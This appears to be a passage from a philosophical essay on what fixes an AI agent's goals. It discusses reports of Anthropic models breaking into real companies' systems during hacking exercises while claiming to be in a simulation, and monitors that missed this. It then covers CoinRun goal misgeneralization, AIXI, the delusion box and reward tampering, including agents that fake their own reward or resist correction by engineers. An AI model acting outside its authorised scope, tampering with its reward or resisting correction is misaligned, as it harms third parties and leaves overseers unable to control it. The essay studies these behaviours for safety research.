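For these three models, Anthropic's evidence supports a fairly definite answer, though much of it consists of what the models wrote when questioned. It remains unclear what Mythos 5 took its targets to be. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and one reason it gave was that the systems' calendars showed the year 2026, which was correct. But when researchers showed the evidence piece by piece to other instances of the same model, those instances judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated evidence as real in about 1 per cent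 of its actions. It also admitted possible harm more often when researchers told it that no operator would read the answer, though the rate rose only from 13 to 27 per cent.

Chalmers distinguishes believing something from supposing it, or taking it as a premise to see what follows. Mythos 5 may have supposed that it was in a simulation because doing so let it carry on. It once observed that a service it had found would work whether simulated or real. The researchers' tools for reading a model's internal activity gave only weak hints that Mythos 5's statements and internal state disagreed.

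Whatever Mythos 5 believed, its statement that it was in a simulation was false. If language models inherit the reference of their words from the people who wrote their training text, "simulation" in a model's reasoning refers to simulations, and the internet is not a simulation. The models differ in this respect from Putnam's brain in a vat, whose word "vat" has no connection to physical vats.

### "Complete the exercise" and "breach this organisation"

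We can describe these models as trying to complete the exercise, which explains why they chose their targets and what made them stop. Opus 4.7 attacked a company that it thought the organisers had included in the exercise, and gave up in reruns where it was told otherwise. The Opus 4.6 version tried eight times to abandon the task after accidentally making its assigned target unreachable. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task in any of the incidents.

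"Breach this organisation" describes what happened, and it is the description that matters to the organisation because it explains why strangers had its data and why Anthropic had to notify it. It works less well as an account of motive. When researchers replaced the real company's name in the research model's record with an invented one, the model never stopped within the ten actions they replayed, so it was plainly not after that company in particular. When Mythos 5 took the step that led to one of its breaches, it had no information about the company it harmed.

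The second description fits Opus 4.7 better, because that model singled out one company and tried to get into its systems. Burge's Alfred believed of a rotten apple that it was wholesome. Similarly, Opus 4.7 targeted a real company that had given no permission, while representing it as a willing participant. It intended to get into the company's systems, but not to do so without permission.

Even "complete the exercise" may be too generous a description of Mythos 5's goal. An agent with that goal should care whether its next target is part of the exercise. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it acted outside its test environment about 45 per cent of the time with or without the added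 evidence. Its goal looks more like getting the flag, whether or not the flag is part of the exercise.

In other reruns, however, the limits of the exercise did have some influence on Mythos 5, though a few turns of its own activity could override them. When one line stated unambiguously that the system was live on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route, but in 22 per cent of cases it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder that only the named systems were in scope stopped it 90 per cent of the time if it came immediately before the model's next step, and 40 per cent if it came three turns earlier. Anthropic describes the model's behaviour as recklessness combined with a bias towards evidence that justified continuing.

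A tool that logs an AI system's goals, of the kind Chalmers wants, might have recorded "complete the exercise" throughout and been right most of the time. It would have missed the breaches, because whether an action completes an exercise or breaks into a company depends on what is at the other end of the connection. Anthropic tested new monitors that read models' reasoning after the fact and found they would have caught the other incidents but missed Mythos 5's, because its reasoning led the monitor, like the model, to conclude that everything was simulated. A monitor that checked the network connection itself would not have needed to know what the model believed.

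## An agent trained where the coin is always at the end

An agent's goal is easier to work out in a simple video game, where researchers control everything and can move one object at a time. The best-known experiment of this kind uses CoinRun, a game in which a character starts on the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The results are from 2021, and the networks were far smaller than a modern language model. People still argue about the results because the agent could have had either of two goals, and its training didn't distinguish between them.

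### The moved coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained neural networks to play CoinRun from the pixels on the screen. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's weights to make actions that led to a reward more likely. The only reward was 10 points for touching the coin, which also ended the attempt. A program generated 100,000 different levels, so an agent could not succeed by memorising a route. In every level, though, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

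The researchers then put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the enemies competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*. It happens when an agent still acts capably in a new environment but earns little reward, because it appears to be pursuing something other than what the reward was for. An agent that dies or gets stuck has a capability failure instead. The reward rule was not at fault, since it rewarded the agent for getting the coin, as the designers intended.

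Even an agent that ignored the coin would sometimes run into it, so the researchers measured how often an agent would touch an invisible one. The trained agents missed the visible coin less often than this baseline, so seeing it apparently made them somewhat more likely to go to it.

"Reaching the end of the level" isn't quite the right description of the agent's goal either. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got that far. The training method also uses a critic, a component that estimates future reward. Its estimate was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. So the critic assigned the most value to reaching the wall, even though the part of the system that chose the actions tended to keep moving right.

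When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents got much better at collecting coins that weren't at the end. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in just the last fifth of the level went on to collect them wherever they were.

### How rare the exceptions can be

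In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues trained a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese was nearly always in the top left corner. They varied the share of mazes with the cheese elsewhere from one in 100,000 to one in ten. With standard training, the mouse kept heading for the corner until that share reached about one in ten, so two per cent is not always enough. In a second game the cheese normally sat on a dish, and the mouse learned to follow the cheese when the two were apart in about 1 per cent of the mazes.

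Rare exceptions have little effect on training because they barely change the average score. Suppose a mouse scores 1 for finding the cheese and 0 otherwise, and the cheese is away from the corner in one maze in 100. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages at least 0.99, while a perfect mouse averages 1. If training stops once the average is within 0.01 of the best possible, it may produce either mouse.

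Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried training on regret, the gap between the agent's score in a maze and the best possible score there. The corner mouse has a regret of 0 in ordinary mazes and 1 in the exceptional ones, so a program that picks the mazes with the most regret will keep picking the exceptions. In the corner game, every version of this method worked when only 1 per cent of the mazes were exceptions. The strongest version, which calculated the best possible score exactly, worked well in all three games at every share of exceptions above zero that the researchers tried. In the third game, where the mouse collects keys to open chests, one version that had to estimate the best score did worse than standard training.

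When there are no exceptions, the method works only if the program can create some. It also needs a reward rule that gives the right answer in those cases, and the researchers assume it has one. Nobody on Earth in Putnam's 1750 could have met either condition for water, because they had no sample of XYZ and no test for it.

### Colour against shape

In another of Langosco and colleagues' tests, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere in a maze. The researchers then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, not counting trials where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. Its goal seemed to be something yellow, whatever the shape.

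In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) looked into why agents trained to reach a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line. They noticed that shrinking the picture before the agent saw it made lines vanish about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze without this flaw and trained over 1,000 agents. Most of those trained on a yellow line still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred the line when it was green instead of red.

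The agent receives colour as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow appears in both the red and green grids. An agent that relied on the green grid to find its target went for the green line, and one that relied on the red grid went for the gem. Which grid an agent came to rely on was arbitrary and could change with the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the levels it trains on. This explanation is incomplete, because in one test an agent's preference between red and green lines accounted for only 56 per cent of the variation in its preference between gem and line. Still, "it wants something yellow" described the target as people see it rather than as the agent detected it.

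*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports the opposite result. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find objects in mazes, most of them first on one object and then on another, and gave each agent choices between all 276 pairs of 24 objects. Shape influenced the choices more than colour did, as in earlier work on networks of the same general type. The preferences were also orderly, although nothing in training had rewarded a consistent ranking. Scores fitted to three quarters of the choices correctly predicted, for about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, which object an agent would pick more often.

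Brown and Young also found that after an agent learned to seek one object and was then trained on another, it still valued features of the first, even those the second lacked. They trained each agent only once, in one game, with one kind of network and one training method, so the ranking of shape over colour may not hold elsewhere.

### Coins and water

In CoinRun's training levels the coin was always at the end, so the agent would have earned the same reward whether it pursued the coin or the end of the level. The Earth agent would likewise have earned the same reward whether it pursued H2O or whatever liquid plays water's role, because on Earth that liquid is H2O.

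The CoinRun agent can see where the coin is, so when the researchers moved it, the agent received different pixels and could have acted differently. Swapping H2O for XYZ, by contrast, leaves the Earth agent's readings unchanged. The CoinRun test is more like offering the Earth agent a liquid that boils at the wrong temperature. Moving the coin gives evidence about what the goal is directed at but leaves open what fixes the goal's content.

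A closer match for XYZ would be a decoy that looks exactly like the coin but earns nothing. An agent trained with coins in random places would presumably run straight to a decoy. Moving the coins in training could not show whether such an agent wanted coins or anything that looks like a coin, because it would behave the same way with either goal.

### Two verdicts on the same run

One view is that the CoinRun agent wants to get to the end of the level, because that is what guides its actions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) presents this as fact, saying that the agent "in fact learns" to go there. Another view is that the agent wants the coin, because the reward selected for getting coins, and goes to the end by mistake. Teleological theories can support this second view if training counts as selection.

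Suppose two engineers each train an agent on CoinRun. One engineer's rule gives 10 points for touching the coin, and the other's gives 10 points for reaching the spot where the coin always is in training. Both rules therefore give points at the same moments during training. If the two runs also start from the same weights and use the same levels, the agents will be duplicates. The engineers then test each agent on ten levels where the coin is off the agents' usual route, and both agents run to the end every time.

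| What fixes the goal | Agent paid for coins | Agent paid for reaching the end |
|---|---|---|
| What the reward rule paid for | Wants coins, fails 10 times out of 10 | Wants the end, succeeds 10 times out of 10 |
| What guides the agent | Wants the end, succeeds 10 times out of 10 | Wants the end, succeeds 10 times out of 10 |

Someone who thinks that the reward rule fixes the goal is therefore an externalist about these agents, since the only difference between them is a line of code that is no longer running. This view explains why ignoring the coin looks like a failure, and it fits the fact that touching the coin caused the reward while reaching the end only coincided with it. The objection is that training adjusted the weights only in response to rewards the agent received, and those were the same under both rules.

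The view that guidance fixes the goal is better at predicting what the agent will do, but it makes it hard to settle on "the end of the level" as the goal. The permeable wall suggests that the goal was to move right, and a closer look might replace that with a list of pixel patterns and button presses, in which case it would be hard to say that the agent had a goal at all.

Langosco and colleagues mostly avoid the dispute by speaking of a "behavioural objective", the reward that an agent appears to optimise. They define it by comparing two explanations of an agent's path, that the agent is pursuing some goal and that it is a device with fixed responses. In a test on computer-generated paths in a grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths leading reliably to the target's former location came from a goal-directed agent. For paths that mostly wandered at random, it gave 0.07. The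 method can choose only among goals that the researchers list in advance, which here were squares of the grid.

The guidance verdict seems more useful for most safety purposes. An engineer who has read the reward rule learns nothing new if we tell her that the agent wants coins, but she does learn something if we tell her that it will run past them.

### The frog and the fly

Philosophers debated this question about frogs long before it came up about video games. Certain cells in a frog's visual system respond to small, dark, moving things, most of which are edible in its normal surroundings. The frog snaps its tongue at flies, but it will also snap at a small dark pellet that an experimenter moves past it. The debate is over whether the signal from those cells means that there is a fly, that there is food, or only that there is something small, dark and moving.

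Millikan holds that the signal represents food, because the frog's ancestors survived by eating what they caught. A frog that swallows a pellet has therefore misrepresented it. The philosopher Karen Neander also starts from natural selection, but she holds that the signal represents something small, dark and moving, because that is what the frog's visual system was selected to detect. On her view the frog represents the pellet correctly, even though the pellet isn't food. Fodor doubted that selection could settle what the signal represents. Where all the small dark moving things are flies, a frog that goes for flies and a frog that goes for small dark moving things eat the same meals and leave the same number of descendants.

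Chalmers finds two ideas behind most theories of content. One is that a state represents whatever it carries information about, and the other is that it represents whatever it makes the system act on. Neither idea settles the frog's case by itself, because in the pond the frog's signal carries information about both flies and small dark moving things, and it makes the frog snap at both.

In CoinRun, unlike the pond, someone wrote down what the selection was for, so a supporter of the coin verdict can point to the code. Researchers can also repeat the selection with the coin moved, and have found that the results depend on how often it moves. But Fodor's point still applies, because an agent trained without any moved coins has the same history whatever would have happened in another run.

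### What looking inside a network can settle

Looking inside a network can correct a hasty description of its behaviour. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained on mazes with the cheese always near the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent often goes to the corner anyway. Yet several of the network's channels (sets of units that each cover the whole maze) track where the cheese is. The paper concludes that the network pursues more than one goal. An observer who had watched the agent only in mazes where it went to the corner would have missed this.

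*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains agents that are easier to read because their policy is a decision tree, a series of simple tests. One agent learned to cross a grid where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava was always in the same place. Its tree was good enough for that grid, but readers could see from it that the agent had not learned to look for the goal in general. The researchers could therefore diagnose goal misgeneralization from the tree, then check the diagnosis in grids where the goal and the lava had moved.

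Neither method could distinguish the two engineers' agents. The agents have the same weights, so anything a researcher finds inside one is also inside the other. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues more broadly that nobody can measure an agent's goals objectively, whether by watching its behaviour or by examining its internal states. In one externalist argument, Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. They say that the mouse is still directed towards cheese, so part of its goal lies outside it.

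The example assumes what it is meant to show. An internalist can say that the mouse wants something yellow and that the yellow things in its maze happen to be cheese. If we put a yellow sponge in the maze and the mouse runs to it, the internalist will say it got what it wanted, and Rajcic and Søgaard can say it made a mistake. Their comparison with an astronaut heading for the Evening Star, and so for Venus, doesn't help, because the Evening Star is Venus, but not all yellow things are cheese.

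Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved separating two groups of points, but the groups had different centres and spreads in each task. They then trained linear and non-linear classifiers to predict from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Neither kind did better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because so many different sets of weights can do the same job that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable.

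The experiment is too limited to support that conclusion. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the failure may reflect the kind of classifier they used. It is also a stretch to call sorting points a goal. Raw weights are hard to interpret, because shuffling a network's hidden units gives a different list of weights that computes the same thing. Researchers more often study a network's activity as it processes an input. Chalmers describes a study in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello, worked out from its activity which squares held black or white tiles, and then altered the activity. The network's moves changed to suit the board that the altered activity represented. For Rajcic and Søgaard's networks, it would probably be enough to give each one points from both tasks and see which it sorted correctly.

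The result has little bearing on externalism. A Twin Earth case needs networks that look the same inside but have different goals, and this result shows that networks with the same task can look different inside. A better classifier might succeed where this one failed, but no classifier given only the weights could distinguish the two engineers' agents.

Rajcic and Søgaard recommend observing agents' behavior in realistic simulations instead of trying to measure their goals. This would have revealed the CoinRun agent's failure only if the simulations had included levels where the coin was not at the end.

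### Three ways to log a goal

A tool that logs an AI system's goals has to record something for the CoinRun agent. Chalmers suggests three ways to deal with externalism in interpretability, the project of explaining AI systems in terms people can understand.

The tool could take facts about the environment as part of its input. Chalmers says it isn't obvious in advance how to specify the environment, and the relevant facts may be unknown. Even in CoinRun, where engineers know everything about the environment, they would have to decide whether to use the reward rule, the layout of the training levels or the agent's current level. If the tool used the reward rule, it would log "collect the coin" for one engineer's agent and "reach the end" for the other's.

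Alternatively, the tool could log only narrow content, which Chalmers thinks may be enough for many interpretability purposes. Both engineers' agents would get the same entry, perhaps "keep moving right", and the engineers could correctly predict from it that both agents will run past a moved coin. The entry would not show that one agent is failing at the job it was built for, but the engineers could work that out by comparing the entry with the reward rule.

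The third way is for the tool to use facts about the environment where it has them and relatively narrow descriptions where it doesn't. This seems the most practical, as long as each entry lists the facts it relies on. For the CoinRun agent, the entry might be "Move right. In every training level, this led to the coin, which earned the reward." An engineer who read that before releasing the agent would know to test it on a level with the coin somewhere else.

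## The delusion box and utility functions over the world

Researchers had to infer the CoinRun agent's goal from its behaviour. In the mathematical theory of ideal agents, the theorist specifies an agent's goal as a utility function, which scores every possible outcome. We can then work out exactly what difference it makes whether the goal is about the agent's inputs or about the world.

### An ideal agent

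The best-known ideal agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI takes an action, its environment sends back an observation, and the cycle repeats. The sequence of actions and observations so far is the agent's *history*. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation, given the history and the latest action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, given the history.

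AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior that gives some probability to every environment a computer program could produce. Each extra bit in the shortest program for an environment halves its prior probability, so AIXI favours simple environments until its observations count against them. Each observation includes a number, the reward, and AIXI follows the policy with the highest expected total reward.

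*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent earns more reward on average over all computable environments, weighted by the prior. Another agent may still earn more in a particular environment. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer could carry out its calculations. It is still useful for studying goals, because when AIXI does something its designers didn't want, we can't blame a lack of intelligence.

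The goal needn't be a reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace the total reward with a much wider class of functions of the history. If the agent acts for a fixed number of steps, its expected utility under a policy π is

Σₑ *w*(*e*) Σₕ *P*(*h* | *e*, π) × *u*(*h*)

Here *w*(*e*) is the prior probability of environment *e*, *P*(*h* | *e*, π) is the probability that policy π leads to history *h* in that environment, and *u*(*h*) is the score of that history. *u* is an observation-based utility function because the score depends only on the agent's record of inputs and actions.

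Some utility functions leave an agent that never stops acting with no best policy. Suppose a controller can open its valve only once, and opening it on day *t* earns a score of 1 − 1/*t*. Opening it a day later always scores higher, but never opening it scores nothing. Wyeth and Hutter rule out such cases by requiring, roughly, that events in the very distant future make very little difference to the score.

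A world-directed utility function *U* scores the state of the world, *s*, instead of the history:

Σₑ *w*(*e*) Σₕ Σₛ *P*(*h*, *s* | *e*, π) × *U*(*s*)

This formula requires environments that determine more than the observations. Wyeth and Hutter define an environment purely by the probabilities it assigns to observations, so Earth and Twin Earth could be the same environment under their definition. To distinguish the two planets, we have to describe what produces the observations, for example with a program that has internal states.

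### The Twin Earth result

Suppose two environments, *E* and *T*, give every history the same probability under every policy. Then any observation-based utility function gives each policy the same expected utility in *E* as in *T*. The expected utility in *E* is the sum over histories of *P*(*h* | *E*, π) × *u*(*h*). Since each *P*(*h* | *E*, π) equals *P*(*h* | *T*, π), this sum equals the expected utility in *T*, so the best policy in *E* is also the best in *T*.

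The proof fails for a world-directed function because the sum then includes the probabilities of world states, which can differ between two environments even when every history has the same probability in both. One example is enough to show that the expected utilities can differ.

Suppose the Earth agent is beside a lake that might hold H2O or XYZ, and its instruments can't distinguish the two. It can pump from the lake, which delivers 10 litres four times out of five and nothing when the pump jams, whichever liquid the lake holds. Or it can burn bottled hydrogen and oxygen, which always produces 6 litres of H2O.

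| Choice | Expected gauge reading, lake of H2O | Expected gauge reading, lake of XYZ | Expected litres of H2O, lake of H2O | Expected litres of H2O, lake of XYZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump from the lake | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Burn the gases | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the utility function is the gauge reading, pumping is better in both cases. If it is litres of H2O, pumping is better beside a lake of H2O and burning is better beside a lake of XYZ.

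The agent can't find out which lake it has. By Bayes's rule, new evidence multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of its probabilities under each. Here that ratio is always 1, so the agent's odds never change. If *p* is its prior probability that the lake holds H2O, pumping is worth 8*p* litres, and the agent should pump only if *p* is above 0.75.

Under AIXI's prior, a one-bit difference in program length can change this choice. Suppose the shortest program for the world with a lake of XYZ is one bit longer than the program for the world with a lake of H2O. The odds are 2 to 1 in favour of H2O, pumping is worth about 5.3 litres, and the agent burns the gases. If the program is two bits longer, the odds are 4 to 1, pumping is worth 6.4 litres, and the agent pumps. But the length of a program depends on the programming language, and the theory doesn't determine which language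 is the right one.

Even an agent that only wants reward can suffer from a bad prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes priors that make AIXI follow a fixed policy forever, even when a better one is available, as long as the fixed policy does tolerably well. The reward agent at least has some chance of learning from its rewards that it is doing badly, while an agent that wants H2O and can't detect it has none.

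### Which agents use the delusion box

The broken gauge in the first choice between tanks gave a false reading by accident. Ring and Orseau's 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* considers agents that can produce false readings for themselves. Each observation passes through a "delusion box" before it reaches the agent, and each of the agent's actions includes a program that tells the box how to change the next observation. At first the box leaves observations unchanged.

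Ring and Orseau considered four AIXI-like agents with different utility functions and argued that three of them would use the box.

The *reinforcement-learning agent* tries to maximize reward, which is a number between 0 and 1 in each observation. It can program the box to replace that number with 1. Suppose it expects to average 0.5 per step without using the box and assigns probability *p* to the box working. Using the box is worth at least *p* per step. Not using it is worth at most 0.5*p* + (1 − *p*), which assumes that the agent would earn the maximum reward if the box doesn't work. The agent therefore uses the box once *p* is above two thirds, and it can become that confident by experimenting. It needs to change only the reward, so it can still receive accurate information about everything else.

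The *goal-seeking agent* scores once, when its observations meet some condition, and each step of delay halves the score. Suppose the condition is that the camera shows a full tank. Filling the tank takes five steps, and the box can show a full tank in one. The agent then uses the box if it gives the box more than a 1 in 16 chance of working.

The *prediction-seeking agent* scores whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It keeps mispredicting the real world, so it programs the box to send simple, repetitive observations. Like the goal-seeking agent, it has to replace its real observations to succeed.

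The *knowledge-seeking agent* gains utility from observations that rule out environments it had considered possible. Observations it has written itself give it no information about the world outside the box. Ring and Orseau conclude that the agent may try the box but will not use it consistently.

Hibbard (2011) notes in *Model-based Utility Functions* that these arguments are not complete proofs. They are convincing for the reinforcement-learning agent, whose use of the box follows almost directly from its definition. The knowledge-seeking agent's utility function is also observation-based, since its score depends on how probable its history was, yet it prefers not to use the box.

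An agent that uses the box may still be dangerous. Ring and Orseau also considered environments that can alter the agent's program, and found that in a simplified case, a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. It can give itself the maximum reward as long as its program remains intact, so it only has to plan for threats to its program. They suggest that a goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe place to use the box, perhaps by hiding or eliminating threats. An agent that wants its camera to show a full tank might therefore ignore the tank and guard the camera against the engineers.

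### Would people use it?

The philosopher Robert Nozick asked a similar question about people in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined an "experience machine" that could give you any experiences you chose beforehand, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Once inside, you would think the experiences were real. Nozick expected most of us to refuse, because we want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just to have the experience of doing so.

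Someone deciding whether to plug into the experience machine judges it by the desires she has now. If she wants to write a novel, the machine won't satisfy that desire, because no novel will exist. The reinforcement-learning agent accepts the delusion box because it wants the input itself. It doesn't need to be deceived, because knowing that it wrote the reward makes no difference to its score.

Most people refuse the machine when philosophers ask them. Dan Weijers reported in 2014 that about five in six of the students he asked turned it down. Some gave reasons that had little to do with wanting contact with reality, such as worrying that the machine would break down.

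Felipe De Brigard suspected that people were also showing status quo bias, a preference for their present situation just because it is the present one. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), he asked students to imagine learning that they had been in an experience machine all along and could now leave. When he said only that their real lives were different, nearly half chose to stay. Nearly nine in ten stayed when told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, and about half stayed when told they were really rich artists living in Monaco. If people refused Nozick's machine simply because they wanted reality, far more of them should have chosen to leave.

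The results count against treating refusal as proof that people care about reality above all, but they are much weaker evidence that people care only about experience. Someone who has spent her life in the machine has her friends and her half-written novel there. On Chalmers's account of simulations, these are real things made of bits, and her thoughts are about them. If she stays to be with those particular friends, nothing outside the machine can satisfy her goal, and her attachment to the status quo is an attachment to part of the world.

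Weijers tried to remove the effect by asking about a stranger who had spent half his life in a machine and half outside it without noticing the switches, and whose best experiences came mostly from the machine. People split almost evenly on what the stranger should choose for his own good. This is a cleaner test, but it asks what is good for someone rather than what he wants, and a person may want to write a real novel even if an imaginary one would do him more good. The surveys support a modest version of Nozick's point, that many people want more than experiences, though how many depends heavily on the question.

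### Utility computed from a model

Hibbard also began with how people avoid deluding themselves. He wrote that he couldn't see or hear his dogs but was confident that they were in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He cared about their happiness and judged it from his mental model of the house. A film doesn't mislead him, because it updates his model of a make-believe world and not his model of the real one.

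He proposed that an AI agent should compute its utility in the same way. The agent first learns a model *m* of its environment, which is the most probable program given its history. It then scores the states that the model says the world might be in:

*u*(*h*) = Σₛ *P*(*s* | *h*, *m*) × *U*(*s*)

In one of his examples, the environment contains something like a switch that is either up or down. It resets at random every four steps and otherwise stays put. The agent scores 1 whenever its previous action correctly guessed the switch's position. It can always guess right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so it averages 0.875. The agent can also overwrite its own view of the switch, but if it keeps doing so, it no longer knows the switch's position and averages 0.5, so it leaves its view alone. An agent that scored by matching the position it *sees* would overwrite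 its view, because doing so could raise its average from 0.875 to 1.

Hibbard argues that an agent of this kind scores well only if it can estimate the state of the world accurately, which requires it to keep observing. But he notes that if the world is deterministic and the agent has learned it perfectly, further observations don't help it, so it has no reason either to avoid the box or to use it. He also proves, under some assumptions, that such an agent won't rewrite its own utility function, since it would judge the change by the function it already has.

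*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) formalizes the contrast by splitting each state of the world into an inner state and a delusion that affects what the agent perceives. An agent whose utility function depends only on the inner state has no incentive to delude itself, while one whose utility function depends on the reward signal gets the most utility from the delusion that fixes the reward at 1.

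Alex Mennen's *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* proposes a similar change to AIXI itself. It makes utility a function of the agent's actions and the program the world runs on, which together determine everything that happens. The agent averages this utility over all the programs that fit its history, whereas Hibbard's agent uses only the most probable one.

The difference matters at the unidentified lake if, for example, the agent thinks the odds are 2 to 1 that the lake holds H2O. Mennen's agent values pumping at about 5.3 litres and burns the gases instead. Hibbard's agent adopts the more probable model, acts as if the lake certainly held H2O, and pumps, expecting 8 litres. If the lake holds XYZ, it gets none. Hibbard accepts that his agents need accurate models. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of a man who mistakes a pistol for a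 hair dryer and shoots himself trying to dry his hair.

### Reward tampering

The delusion box is an example of what Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call reward tampering in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Engineers usually give an agent a reward function, a piece of code that turns information about the world into a number. The agent can tamper with the code or with the information that reaches it. For example, a self-driving car tampers with the information if it exploits a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination. They also mention virtual reality headsets, which people invent partly to fool their own reward functions.

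To find out when tampering could increase an agent's reward, they draw a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it influences. Changing something can be a means to reward only if a chain of arrows leads from the agent's action through that thing to the reward. For an ordinary agent with a camera, such a chain runs from the action to the way the camera represents the world, then to the observation, and then to the reward. Without such a chain, the agent can't gain by tampering, but a chain doesn't guarantee that it can.

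An agent that plans according to its current reward function has no reason to tamper with the code, because it judges a rewritten function by its present standards, as Nozick expected people to judge his experience machine. But if it expects to act on the new function later, it may also resist engineers' attempts to correct a mistake in the old one. Everitt and colleagues suggest an agent that plans as though its current function will always guide it, even when it can foresee a change. This agent has no reason to cause the change or to prevent it.

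The philosopher Daniel Dewey had proposed a different approach in *Learning What to Value* (2011), arguing that an agent built to maximise reward has a goal that doesn't match human goals. His agent begins with a pool of possible utility functions and learns from its history how probable each one is. It scores a history by the average:

*u*(*h*) = Σ *P*(*U* | *h*) × *U*(*h*), summed over the utility functions *U* in the pool

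Suppose the Earth agent can store 10 litres of XYZ or 6 litres of H2O, and thinks it equally likely that its engineers want any drinkable liquid or only H2O. They are about to send it a message telling it which. If it waits, it can expect 8 litres that count, the average of 10 and 6. It could instead block the message and forge one that says any drinkable liquid will do. If its updating rule treats every message as genuine, the forgery makes it confident that XYZ counts, so it expects 10 litres. If the rule accounts for the agent having written the message, the agent learns nothing from the forgery. It would then expect 5 litres from storing XYZ and 6 from storing H2O, so even its better option is 2 litres worse than waiting.

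The outcome therefore depends on the rule for updating. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent can't learn this rule from its data, because it never observes which utility function is correct, so the designers have to supply it. One alternative they discuss is for the agent to pursue whatever reward function its engineers would have given it if it had followed some safe policy, such as staying beside them and doing nothing else. The agent's actual actions can't change which reward function that would have been.

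### Why the contrast is less sharp than it looks

An agent that maximises a world-directed utility function also maximises an observation-based one, even though observation-based functions seem to lead to the delusion box and world-directed ones seem to avoid it.

The agent chooses its actions on the basis of its history alone. So the probability that policy π and environment *e* produce both history *h* and state *s* is a product of two parts. One part, π(*h*), is the probability that the policy takes the actions in *h* when it receives the observations in *h*. The other, *e*(*h*, *s*), is the probability that the environment supplies those observations and is in state *s*, given those actions. Let *P*(*h* | π) be the agent's overall probability for the history, averaged over environments. We can then rewrite the expected utility of a world-directed agent:

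Σₑ *w*(*e*) Σₕ Σₛ π(*h*) × *e*(*h*, *s*) × *U*(*s*) = Σₕ *P*(*h* | π) × *u*\*(*h*)

where *u*\*(*h*) = Σₑ Σₛ *P*(*e*, *s* | *h*) × *U*(*s*)

The new function *u*\* is the average score of the world's possible states, given the history. The policy terms cancel when we calculate *P*(*e*, *s* | *h*), so *u*\* depends only on the history. An agent that maximises *u*\* makes the same choices as the world-directed agent.

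Here is *u*\* for the agent beside the lake, when its utility function is litres of H2O:

| History | Score if the odds are 4 to 1 for H2O | Score if the odds are 2 to 1 for H2O |
|---|---|---|
| Pumped, gauge reads 10 | 8 | 6.7 |
| Pumped, pump jammed | 0 | 0 |
| Burned the gases, gauge reads 6 | 6 | 6 |

An engineer could type one of these columns into a controller that has no concept of H2O. With the left-hand column the controller would pump, and with the right-hand column it would burn the gases, as the world-directed agent does.

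Other writers have noticed parts of this. Hibbard remarks in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that a model-based utility function must be a function of the entire history, because the agent infers its model from all of it. Everitt and colleagues observe that a belief can't contain more information than the history it summarises, so a history-based reward can capture any task that a belief-based reward can. They even show that a history-based reward can avoid input tampering if the agent receives it only as long as it has followed a policy that does the task. This solution is useless in practice, since anyone who knew the policy could simply install it.

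The reinforcement-learning agent uses the delusion box because its utility function counts the reward however it was produced. But the agent's history also includes the program it sent to the box, and a utility function can take that into account. A function such as *u*\* assigns no utility to a reading of 10 that the agent programmed the box to produce, because the model built into the function implies that such a reading is no evidence of water. This protection depends on the quality of the model. An observation-based function with a good model is safer than a world-directed function combined with a prior that gives high probability to the wrong worlds.

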